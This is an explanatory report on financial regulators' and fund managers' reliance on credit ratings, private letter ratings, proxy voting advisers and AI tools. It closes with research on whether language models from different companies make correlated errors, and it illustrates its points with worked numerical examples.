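The last column shows the problem. Each insurer has set aside about $30, which covers only the loss the model expects. Capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected. If the $70 is an average of two equally likely outcomes, $90 and $50, the third insurer has an even chance of losing another $20, with 35 cents of capital to absorb it. A 20% charge for a poor rating on the same $70 would have left the insurer with $14 of capital.

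Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry*, studied what insurers did under the new system. In the working-paper version, Becker and colleagues concluded that the system effectively eliminated capital requirements for these mortgage securities and reduced the capital insurers needed by more than $18 billion at the time of the change. By 2015, mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield (riskier) assets in insurers' bond portfolios, mainly because insurers had become less inclined to sell the poorly rated ones they already owned.

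After the change, insurers were much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. Becker and colleagues found that this pattern was stronger among financially constrained insurers, which have the most to gain from low capital requirements but are the least able to absorb a bad outcome. A falling market might also have made everyone reluctant to sell mortgage securities, so the researchers compared holdings that had nearly equal expected shortfalls but fell on opposite sides of a cut-off and needed very different amounts of capital. This comparison let them attribute the behaviour to the capital rule.

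An insurer that can wait for repayment may do better by keeping downgraded securities than by selling them when prices are lowest. Forced sales had also helped to freeze the mortgage market in 2007, and the NAIC's change probably prevented more of them. But regulators could have temporarily suspended the pressure to sell while keeping a buffer against further losses.

Accurate estimates from PIMCO would not prevent this. In the example, the $70 is exactly right on average, but the third insurer is still undercapitalised because the formula treats an expected loss as if it were the worst case. An inaccurate estimate would add an error shared by every insurer, whereas under the old system Moody's and S&P could at least disagree. If the estimate had been $80 when the right figure was $70, every insurer with a book price of $80 would have received the best designation while facing an expected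 loss of $10.

### Ratings that few people see

The NAIC kept using ratings for most other bonds. Under an arrangement called filing exemption, an insurer's bond receives the designation that corresponds to its credit rating, without review by NAIC staff. The arrangement covers roughly 80% of the fixed-income securities that US insurers own, according to *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Callahan, 2025).

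A growing number of these ratings are private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer and a limited number of others, such as the insurers buying the debt. They suit private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders) because the borrower can keep its finances confidential. Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are now privately placed (Rosanes, 2026, *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*), although not all of them have private ratings.

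Private letter ratings rose from 3,879 of the 15,549 securities filings the NAIC reviewed in 2023 (25%) to 8,229 of 19,443 in 2024 (42%). All other filings fell slightly, from 11,670 to 11,214, so private ratings account for the whole increase in filings. These figures do not measure the amount of money involved. Callahan cites an SEC finding that small and medium-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use.

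An insurer has a reason to want a generous private rating. Suppose it lends $100 million to a company that deserves a BB, just below investment grade. If the capital charge is 5% for BB and 1.5% for BBB, a BBB rating frees $3.5 million of capital while the insurer still earns the interest on a riskier loan. The borrower also prefers the higher grade. A sceptical outsider can challenge a public rating, as Egan-Jones did for its subscribers when it rated a company lower than S&P did, but nearly everyone who sees a private rating benefits if it is high. The SEC raised a similar concern when it refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the 10% revenue limit.

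### Whether private ratings are too high

An incentive to inflate ratings does not prove that they are inflated. NAIC staff compared a sample of private ratings with their own assessments of the same securities and found that the private ratings were higher on average. Critics objected that the sample was small. The result also depends on how staff choose securities to assess. Suppose half of all private ratings are two notches (steps on the rating scale) too high and half are two notches too low, so the average error is zero. If staff look mainly at ratings that seem generous, and 80 of the 100 they examine are too high, they will find an average inflation of (80 × 2 − 20 × 2) / 100 = 1.2 notches, even though there is none overall.

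A larger problem is that such a comparison can't show who is right. The agency may have been lenient, or NAIC staff may have been too strict because they had less information about the borrower. Later losses are better evidence. A Columbia Business School paper used life insurers' investment filings to study private letter ratings and impairments (reductions in an asset's recorded value when the owner no longer expects full repayment). KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026) disputes the paper under the heading "Much Ado About Nothing". KBRA's objections are worth considering, but they shouldn't be trusted automatically because it sells private ratings.

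The International Center for Law & Economics' *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026) found that insurers with more private debt are not financially weaker than others, and that an insurer's estimated risk of insolvency did not rise when it bought more private debt. These findings are reassuring about private debt as an investment, but they provide little evidence about whether the ratings are accurate. An insurer can remain sound with several overrated loans if they are a small part of its portfolio, and moderate losses need not make it insolvent.

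On this evidence, private ratings may well be somewhat generous, but nobody has shown how generous. The question is hard to settle because there are so few defaults. Suppose an agency has privately rated 200 loans at a grade that implies a 1% default rate, or two defaults. Even if the ratings are right and the defaults are independent, there is about a one-in-seven chance of four or more. A regulator who sees four defaults therefore can't tell whether the loans are twice as risky as their grade implies or the agency was unlucky.

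### The regulators begin to check

The NAIC has admitted to "blind reliance" on the agencies. In 2024 it relied on their ratings for more than 152,000 securities, according to its *Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group* (2026). It had no process for checking that a given grade meant the same thing at different agencies, and it used conversion tables the agencies had supplied.

The NAIC also concedes in a policy brief that an agency needed only SEC registration to become eligible. Since the SEC is not allowed to judge the substance of ratings, neither regulator was checking the quality of the ratings used to set insurers' capital requirements.

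The NAIC's Financial Condition Committee voted in August 2024 to let staff challenge ratings they consider too optimistic. Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* explains that staff can remove a security's filing exemption, so it no longer receives its NAIC designation automatically. The power was due to start in January 2026, but the NAIC delayed it. It was operational by August 2026, according to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026). KBRA stresses that each challenge concerns a single security and that a higher capital requirement is not a loss.

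The NAIC also wants to check the agencies themselves. Under a framework it proposed in May 2026 with help from the accounting firm PwC, it would test whether securities with equivalent ratings from different agencies default at similar rates, and whether agencies agree when they rate the same security. Staff would look most closely at the riskiest groups, rate a sample of securities independently and examine the agencies' methods. This goes further than the SEC can, because the NAIC is a user of ratings deciding which ones it will accept.

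The framework allows the agency's rating to differ from the NAIC's own by up to three notches. Some tolerance is sensible, since honest analysts disagree. But moving from BB+ to BBB takes only two notches and turns a junk bond into an investment-grade one, so an agency could rate bonds generously at the boundary that matters most and stay within the limit. The proposal also includes a check for recurring differences, which partly addresses this problem. After receiving comments, the NAIC asked in August for a revised version.

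From 31 December 2026, insurers must also disclose the total book value of holdings that depend on private letter ratings, which will appear in these reports for the first time (Mayer Brown, 2026). Outsiders still won't see the ratings themselves. Insurers are resisting some of the wider changes. In October, life insurers opposed a proposal on capital for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*).

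Moving more of the judgement to the NAIC carries its own risk, because a public body can be a single point of failure just as a company can. In June 2026 hackers breached the system that assigns designations, which disrupted financial reporting across the insurance industry and forced the NAIC to extend its deadlines for filing private ratings (Recamara, 2026, *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*). An error by the NAIC's staff can also affect every insurer.

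### The next supplier

A capital formula needs a number for every security. For mortgage securities, the NAIC replaced the large agencies' ratings with numbers from PIMCO. As insurers moved into private credit, smaller agencies supplied the numbers in private letters. Each supplier avoided a weakness of the old arrangement, since issuers could not choose PIMCO and the smaller agencies reduced the dominance of the big three. But regulators took years to examine the new weaknesses, because their post-crisis rules were aimed at the previous supplier's faults.

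AI providers could fill the same demand at small banks. An employee with 50 bonds to review can have an AI model draft all 50 assessments in an afternoon, and the bank can satisfy the OCC's rule if someone there checks the work and takes responsibility for it. That could be better than reading a letter grade, because the draft gives reasons that the bank can test. But if most of the 883 small institutions use the same model, their separate files may all underestimate the same risk. Examiners would notice only if they asked each bank which model it used and compared different banks' files on the same bond.

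## Shareholder voting advice: from two advisers to AI

Fund managers vote at the annual meetings of the companies whose shares they hold, and for decades many have bought voting recommendations from two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Some have already replaced these advisers with AI. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using both firms for its American votes and switched to its own AI tool.

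### Why fund managers buy recommendations

Shareholders elect directors, approve mergers and give their view of executives' pay in "say-on-pay" votes. Most vote by proxy, meaning without attending the meeting. A fund with shares in 3,000 companies, each with ten items on its ballot, faces 30,000 decisions a year, most of them in spring.

Fund managers rarely earn back the cost of carefully researching each shareholder vote. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of a company's shares, and a better vote would raise the company's value by 0.1%. The fund's investors gain $10,000. A manager that charges 0.05% of assets earns an extra $5 a year, and rival funds that own shares in the same company benefit without doing any research.

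Regulation added to the demand for voting advice. The SEC's *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a January 2026 speech by the director of its investment management division, traces the history to 1988, when the Labor Department told pension managers that voting was part of their duty to clients. The SEC adopted a similar principle in 2003, and managers came to believe that they had to vote every share. Mutual funds also had to start disclosing their votes in 2003, which encouraged them to buy outside help, as Sangiorgi and Spatt note. In 2004, SEC staff indicated in letters to ISS and Egan-Jones, which sells both voting advice and ratings, that a manager could avoid a conflict of interest by handing the vote to an adviser.

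The SEC has since withdrawn the letters, and the director conceded that managers may have come to see voting advice as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor". Voting advice had less legal force than a credit rating, since no rule required a recommendation from ISS, but following one was safer for a manager than defending its own decision.

ISS opened in 1985 and Glass Lewis in 2003. As with rating agencies, economies of scale favour large firms. By 2021 ISS had 48% of the market and Glass Lewis 42%, measured by the assets of the investors they advised, according to Banking Dive.

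### How a recommendation frames the vote

A ballot usually lets a shareholder vote for, vote against or abstain. An adviser therefore can't leave out an option the way the AI model did with the council's budget. The adviser has more influence over what counts as a good reason to vote one way or the other.

Suppose a chief executive earns $12 million and the company's shares returned 6% last year. The pay looks modest compared with a peer group whose median pay is $14 million and median return is 5%, but excessive compared with one whose medians are $9 million and 9%. Both groups may be defensible, but an investor who reads only the final comparison may not realise that the conclusion depends on the choice of peers.

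The adviser's voting software can also set the default by filling in a client's ballot with the adviser's recommendations and submitting it unless someone changes them. Managers may override a recommendation, but the SEC director pointed out that overriding any default takes effort. A manager with 30,000 items to vote on has little time to do that.

David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal found in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015) that many companies changed their pay plans before the shareholder vote to suit the advisers' known preferences, and that share prices reacted negatively to the changes. These companies may then receive a favourable recommendation and a comfortable majority, so vote totals understate the advisers' influence.

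### Separating influence from agreement

Many investors vote almost exactly as an adviser recommends. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that more than a quarter of American mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Paul Rose, in *Proxy Advisors and Market Power* (2021), counted 114 institutional investors that voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020. A fund could think about its votes and still match an adviser's recommendations, because most ballot items are routine and the manager may have chosen an adviser that shares its views.

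The same problem affects vote totals. If ISS opposes a pay plan and 40% of shareholders vote against it, they may have followed ISS or disliked the plan for the same reasons ISS did.

Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen found a way to separate the two in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at a company's pay if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below its industry's median. Companies that failed this screen were more likely to receive a negative recommendation. But companies just below the median hardly differ from those just above it, so shareholders who judged for themselves should have treated them alike.

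For example, if falling just below the line raised the chance of a negative recommendation by 20 percentage points and lowered average support by 5 points, a negative recommendation would reduce support by 5 / 0.20 = 25 points. The 20 and the 5 are invented, but Malenko and Shen did find a 25-point reduction. The estimate applies to companies near the line, where the case for or against the pay plan may be close and shareholders may be more willing to accept advice. Say-on-pay votes were also new to most American companies at the time of the study, so the effect may differ today.

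### When the adviser also sells consulting

Investors pay for voting recommendations, much as they do for investor-pays ratings. But ISS also owns ISS-Corporate, which sells companies data and advice on pay and governance. A company may suspect that buying this advice will help it get a favourable recommendation, or that refusing will hurt its chances.

ISS replies that ISS-Corporate is a separate business with its own staff, that a firewall keeps research analysts from learning who its customers are, and that customers get no special treatment. Although such a firewall can keep analysts from considering fees, the parent company still has an interest in criteria that are complicated and change often, because those make companies more eager to buy help. This incentive is not evidence that ISS writes its criteria with consulting sales in mind. Glass Lewis has long advertised that it does not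 sell this kind of consulting.

Egan-Jones' *Asset Managers Move Away from Structurally Conflicted Proxy Advisors* calls for voting advice, corporate consulting, ballot distribution and vote counting to be completely separated. It also objects to a newer firm that started with software for passing votes through to fund investors and now sells AI-driven voting advice. Egan-Jones has its own interest in the argument because it competes for the clients that ISS and Glass Lewis might lose.

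### The clients and the government turn away

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single standard recommendation. It had faced Republican criticism over its diversity and environmental criteria, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). ISS had recently launched research without voting recommendations, as Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch 'benchmark' or 'house' policies from 2027* (2025) reported.

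On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the two firms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Protects American Investors* (2025) said the order was meant to curb advisers that put "radical political agendas" ahead of investors' returns. The order directed the SEC to consider making advisers register and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. It also directed the SEC to consider when managers who use the same adviser should count as a group under securities law, which can require them to disclose their combined holdings. The same question could arise for managers who use the same AI model.

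JPMorgan announced its break with proxy advisers weeks later. It had complained that advisers supplied inaccurate data and encouraged laziness among investors, according to *Proxy Advisors* (2026), a Georgetown University briefing. The bank replaced them with Proxy IQ, an AI platform that analyses the bank's own data from more than 3,000 company meetings, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. Fortune (2026) called the switch the first such move by a major asset manager.

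Wells Fargo's wealth management business followed on 28 January. Wells Fargo (2026) described its own voting policy, which it administers with help from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes. Ahmadi's *2026 Proxy Season* describes both banks' systems as AI-powered. The change at Wells Fargo is limited in scope, because another firm, Allspring, manages the Wells Fargo mutual funds and votes their shares, as Romanek's *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* points out.

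Glass Lewis has since delayed its change until September 2027. It will then offer four reports, each with its own recommendations, ranging from one lenient towards companies with strong returns to one that emphasises sustainability. Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026) predicts that only one of the four, "Foundational Governance", will have substantial influence on American votes about pay and directors. All four may also use the same criteria for pay and governance, in which case clients could get the same advice on a chief executive's bonus whichever report they chose.

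### The 2026 voting season

In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues tested whether ISS had lost influence. They measured the gap in average support between the items ISS backed and those it opposed at S&P 500 annual meetings in the first half of 2026. They reasoned that the gap should have shrunk if ISS mattered less. In the table, going against management means that ISS opposed a pay plan or director, or supported a shareholder proposal.

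| Type of vote | ISS went against management, 2025 | 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say-on-pay | 9.2% | 8.3% | 26 points | 28 points |
| Social proposals | 15% | 13% | 18 points | 24 points |
| Governance proposals | 55% | 66% | 35 points | 23 points |
| Directors | 2.5% | 3% | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |

Carter and colleagues conclude that ISS's influence has not waned. But the gap widened wherever ISS opposed management less often and narrowed wherever it did so more often. This could happen even if ISS's influence stayed the same, because an adviser that drops its marginal objections is left opposing only the cases that shareholders dislike most.

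Suppose 100 companies put their pay plans to a vote. Without advice, 90 good plans would get 93% support, five doubtful ones 85% and five bad ones 70%. In the first year the adviser opposes the doubtful and bad plans, and each negative recommendation lowers support by 15 points. The opposed plans average 62.5%, 30.5 points below the rest. In the second year the adviser opposes only the bad plans, and each negative recommendation lowers support by only 10 points. Those plans now get 60%, while the others average 92.6%. The gap has grown to 32.6 points even though the adviser's influence has fallen by a third.

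The season was also a weak test of the switch to AI. A manager that holds 2% of a company's shares can move the total by at most two percentage points by changing its vote. According to Banking Dive, JPMorgan had also planned to remove outside recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024, so it may have stopped following them well before it stopped buying the research.

Overall results changed little. Say-on-pay support reached a five-year high, according to Sessing and Sayo's ISS-Corporate memo, *U.S. Proxy Season*. *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) noted that advisers and large investors' own voting teams mostly agreed on which pay items deserved low support. The advisers may have been giving most clients the same answer those clients would have reached anyway, or the in-house teams may have absorbed the advisers'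 criteria over the years.

The SEC has since given managers another way to depend less on advisers. In its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued on 2 December 2026, the SEC confirmed that an index fund's manager may agree with its client not to vote. Managers may also use mirror voting, in which they vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders, as EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) explains. Mirroring can give the remaining advice more influence. If index funds hold 30% of the shares and mirror the rest, investors who hold 20% and follow ISS decide 20 / 70, or about 29%, of the outcome. The effect is smaller if the index funds had been following ISS.

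### Own judgement or a shared model

The SEC director made the optimistic case that an AI agent could read hundreds of company filings, compare them with a manager's stated values and recommend votes "pretty much, for free". Funds would then have much less reason to share an adviser. If a model can assess a ballot item for ten cents, the fund with 30,000 items pays $3,000 and can afford to apply its own criteria.

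But managers that write separate criteria still depend on the same reading of the filings if they use the same model. Suppose three managers have different policies on pay. One opposes any plan in which less than half the shares depend on performance, another requires at least 60%, and a third weighs that proportion alongside five other factors. Their shared model misclassifies a new type of award as performance-based. Each manager applies its own policy faithfully, but all three approve plans that they meant to oppose.

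Press reports on JPMorgan's memo do not identify the model behind Proxy IQ, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has this kind of link to other managers' tools. In-house software often runs on an outside model, and many financial firms use the same few AI providers. Managers can also buy a finished product, such as Tumelo's voting research tool, ProxyBeacon. Dina (2026) reported in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* that Glass Lewis merged in September 2026 with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company. A manager that gave up an adviser's recommendations could still end up buying that adviser's AI.

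In *AI and the Future of Proxy Research* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), Tumelo describes its accuracy tests in unusual detail. Its staff corrected a set of answers to real users' questions. Language models then rechecked the staff's labels and now score the tool's output. One measure is whether the source documents support each answer. This should catch invented facts, but an answer can pass while omitting a clause in a pay plan that would have changed the vote. A model that rechecks the labels may overlook the same clause.

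A shared AI model would be harder to scrutinize than ISS, which publishes its voting guidelines, so a company knows which test it failed and can argue with it. However, Meridian Compensation Partners (2026) said it was unclear whether AI analysis would make the reasons for votes less transparent. Companies are already preparing for AI analysis, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026) advises them to consider how AI models could read their explanations. Text that a widely used model rates favorably could win votes from several managers at once, much as banks once designed securities to suit a rating model.

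American mutual funds must publish their votes, so outsiders can examine them, unlike banks' loan files. To interpret those votes, outsiders would also need to know which model and version each manager uses, who wrote the criteria and chose the peer groups, and how often staff change the vote that the tool drafts. The last figure means little by itself, because a manager that accepts 99.8% of the drafts may have stopped reading them or may have written such clear instructions that the tool rarely makes mistakes.

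Agreement between managers is also ambiguous, because competent readers of the same bad pay plan should reach the same view. Changes in their votes after a model update would be better evidence. If several managers with different written policies start opposing the same type of share award just after their shared model is updated, and managers who use other models do not, the update is the most likely cause. Anyone could make that comparison from public voting records if managers disclosed which model they used and when it was updated.

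## Whether models from different AI companies make the same mistakes

A fund manager who replaces a shared voting adviser with AI, or a bank that signs contracts with three AI companies, gets independent judgement only if the models make mistakes on different cases. Monoculture is the usual name for many decision-makers using the same model, or models that behave alike. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. Several studies have found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but researchers disagree about how much agreement to expect from unrelated models.

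### Two employers and one ranking

Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use the ranking from an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, whereas their own rankings would have independent errors.

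In an invented example, the pool has one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones. The algorithm is better than either firm at spotting the outstanding candidate:

| Where the outstanding candidate ranks | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own ranking | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The algorithm's ranking | 70% | 15% | 15% |

Suppose each firm uses its own ranking. The firm that hires first gets the outstanding candidate 60% of the time. When the first firm picks someone else, the second firm gets the outstanding candidate if it ranked that person first (60%), or if it ranked that person second and the first firm has already hired its favourite (half of 20%). The second firm therefore succeeds in 70% of these cases, so one of the two firms hires the outstanding candidate 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time.

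If both firms use the algorithm, the first firm hires the outstanding candidate 70% of the time. When the algorithm's top choice is wrong, the second firm hires the next name on the same list, who is the outstanding candidate only half the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate is 70% + 30% × 50% = 85%. Hiring is worse even though the ranking is better, because the second firm no longer judges the candidates independently.

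Neither firm can fix this alone. Each is equally likely to hire first, so their chances of getting the outstanding candidate are:

| Rankings used | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 44% | 44% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its own | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Both then end up worse off than if the algorithm had never existed.

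Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen however accurate the firms' own rankings are, under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must benefit when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Many standard models of ranking meet these conditions, but some don't. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, a firm can do better by copying its rival's list.

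The loss is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the hires are worth about 4% less than if both firms had used human evaluators. A good enough algorithm removes the loss. If the algorithm in the example ranked the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, one of the firms would hire that person 90% of the time, compared with 88% if both used human evaluators.

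Later theory is also fairly reassuring about overall welfare. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk is not grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the algorithm. It also notes that a shared algorithm can combine many independent assessments. In its simulations, firms that shared such a combined algorithm hired best, firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worse. Sharing an algorithm need not reduce the number of independent assessments, but it is harmful when it does.

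These totals measure the quality of the people hired and leave out what happens to those rejected. An applicant one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but that doesn't help if the second employer's model makes the same mistake.

### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. It uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

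When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or built on the same architecture had more errors in common. But accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these similarities. A bank that wants a second opinion may therefore choose the best model from each of three companies and get three with similar weaknesses. One model from Google and one from the AI company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between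 them.

The researchers then simulated a job market with up to 20 firms. Each firm used an AI model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose randomly and independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. If all the firms used one model and got the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

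Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and 20 careful recruiters would have rejected them too. The simulation shows how much the models agreed, but the 20% figure doesn't separate shared mistakes from correct rejections.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, found less exclusion when they tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but few people received an unfavourable prediction from every model. Rewording the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions. The simulated job market's strict cut-off may explain part of the difference, since applicants are much more likely to be rejected everywhere when each firm rejects three quarters of them.

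Evidence from real hiring is scarcer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used applicant data from one vendor, pymetrics. About 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one position where the model had an adverse impact, favouring Black applicants at a substantially lower rate. The data show that one vendor's models can disadvantage the same group at several employers, but not whether a rival vendor's models would have done the same.

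### When three forecasters count as one

Multiple-choice tests differ greatly from the judgements about the future that institutions often need. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a 70% forecast for something that did not happen has an error of +0.7.

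The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Some models may have learned the outcomes during training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent models. Suppose *n* models have errors of the same variance, *s*², and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The error of their average forecast then has a variance of

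(*s*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors were independent, the variance would be just *s*² divided by the number of models. The *n* correlated models therefore reduce variance only as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For Spiro's three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / *r*, which is 1.3 here.

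Even a slight correlation matters in a large group. The decisions of the 200 lenders who shared one adviser had a correlation of only 0.04, because the adviser's tilt accounted for 0.01 of each decision's variance of 0.25. By the formula, the 200 lenders were equivalent to 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.04), or about 22, independent lenders.

The formula is sound, but Spiro's correlation can be high even when forecasters disagree, because their errors are all measured against the same outcome. If one forecaster always says 30% and another always says 70%, their errors are −0.7 and −0.3 when the event happens, and +0.3 and +0.7 when it doesn't. Both errors change by the same amount, so their correlation is 1, and the formula counts the two forecasters as one even though they disagree on every question.

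Unrelated forecasts that vary can also have highly correlated errors, because they are compared with the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters independently choose random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than Spiro found. Three perfect forecasters of a fair coin would all say 50%, and their errors would have a correlation of 1 although none of them made a mistake.

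Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models share faults. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research, but a fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions. A better test would measure the correlation between the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the random example, both correlations would be zero.

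Other results in the study suggest a shared bias more directly. All three models gave probabilities that were, on average, 7 to 14 percentage points too high. Their squared errors were about twice as large as the Metaculus community's.

Spiro also tested whether such biases had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Metaculus forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced, but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a real influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and may be less likely than a busy loan officer to adopt a model's answer.

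### How much agreement to expect

Any claim that models agree too much needs a null model, an assumption about how often independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that the choice of null model can decide the result.

If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both will be wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They should therefore be right or wrong together on 68% of questions. If the figure is 76% instead, their errors seem to be correlated.

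Now suppose both models get every question right in the easy half of a test, and each gets 60% right in the hard half. Each is still 80% accurate overall. They always match on easy questions, and if their errors on hard ones are independent, they match on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of those. They therefore match on 76% of all questions, and difficulty explains all of the apparent excess over the 68% expected if every question were equally hard.

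The one-third baseline for HELM has a similar weakness, because it assumes that models that err are equally likely to choose any wrong option. Suppose one of the three wrong options attracts three quarters of wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally. Two independent models that both err will then choose the same option 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues observed. Real questions vary, so this example doesn't prove that the models were independent, but it shows that the gap between 33% and 60% can't be read as a measure of monoculture.

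Jo and colleagues tested this on real data by adding difficulty to the null model for both leaderboards. They estimated the difficulty of each answer option as well as each model's ability. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations between models became slightly negative.

However, analysts have to estimate the difficulty of the questions from the models' own answers. Suppose an analyst tests ten copies of one model on 100 questions, and all ten get the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. The analyst may conclude that 80 questions are trivially easy and 20 are impossible. These difficulty estimates explain every answer and leave no excess agreement, even though the models are identical.

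If the analyst adds ten different models that are also 80% accurate but get half of those 20 questions right, the average success rate on the 20 rises from zero to 25%, so the questions no longer look impossible. Two independent models with a 25% chance of success should match on such a question 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The copies match every time, so the analyst can now see that they behave alike.

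The same thing happened with real models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, they seemed nearly independent, and correlations appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. This makes monoculture hardest to detect when it is most complete. If every leading model had the same blind spot, researchers who tested only leading models could mistake it for a set of hard questions.

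A more elaborate null model doesn't solve this problem, because Jo and colleagues proved that a null model with enough hidden characteristics can explain any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, using a diverse set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or the sample was too uniform to show otherwise. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was real.

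A supervisor who wants to know how many banks will misjudge a new kind of loan at once needs the total rate of joint error, whether it comes from the difficulty of the loans or from similar training. The dispute over the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Switching to another model won't help if the loans are hard for everybody, but a human specialist might catch the error if they are hard only for AI models.

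### Tests of more recent models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that had to pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers, the three judges were 91% to 93% accurate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies had about as many errors in common as judges from the same company. Ten judgements from smaller open-weight models had a lower average correlation, 0.21, and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

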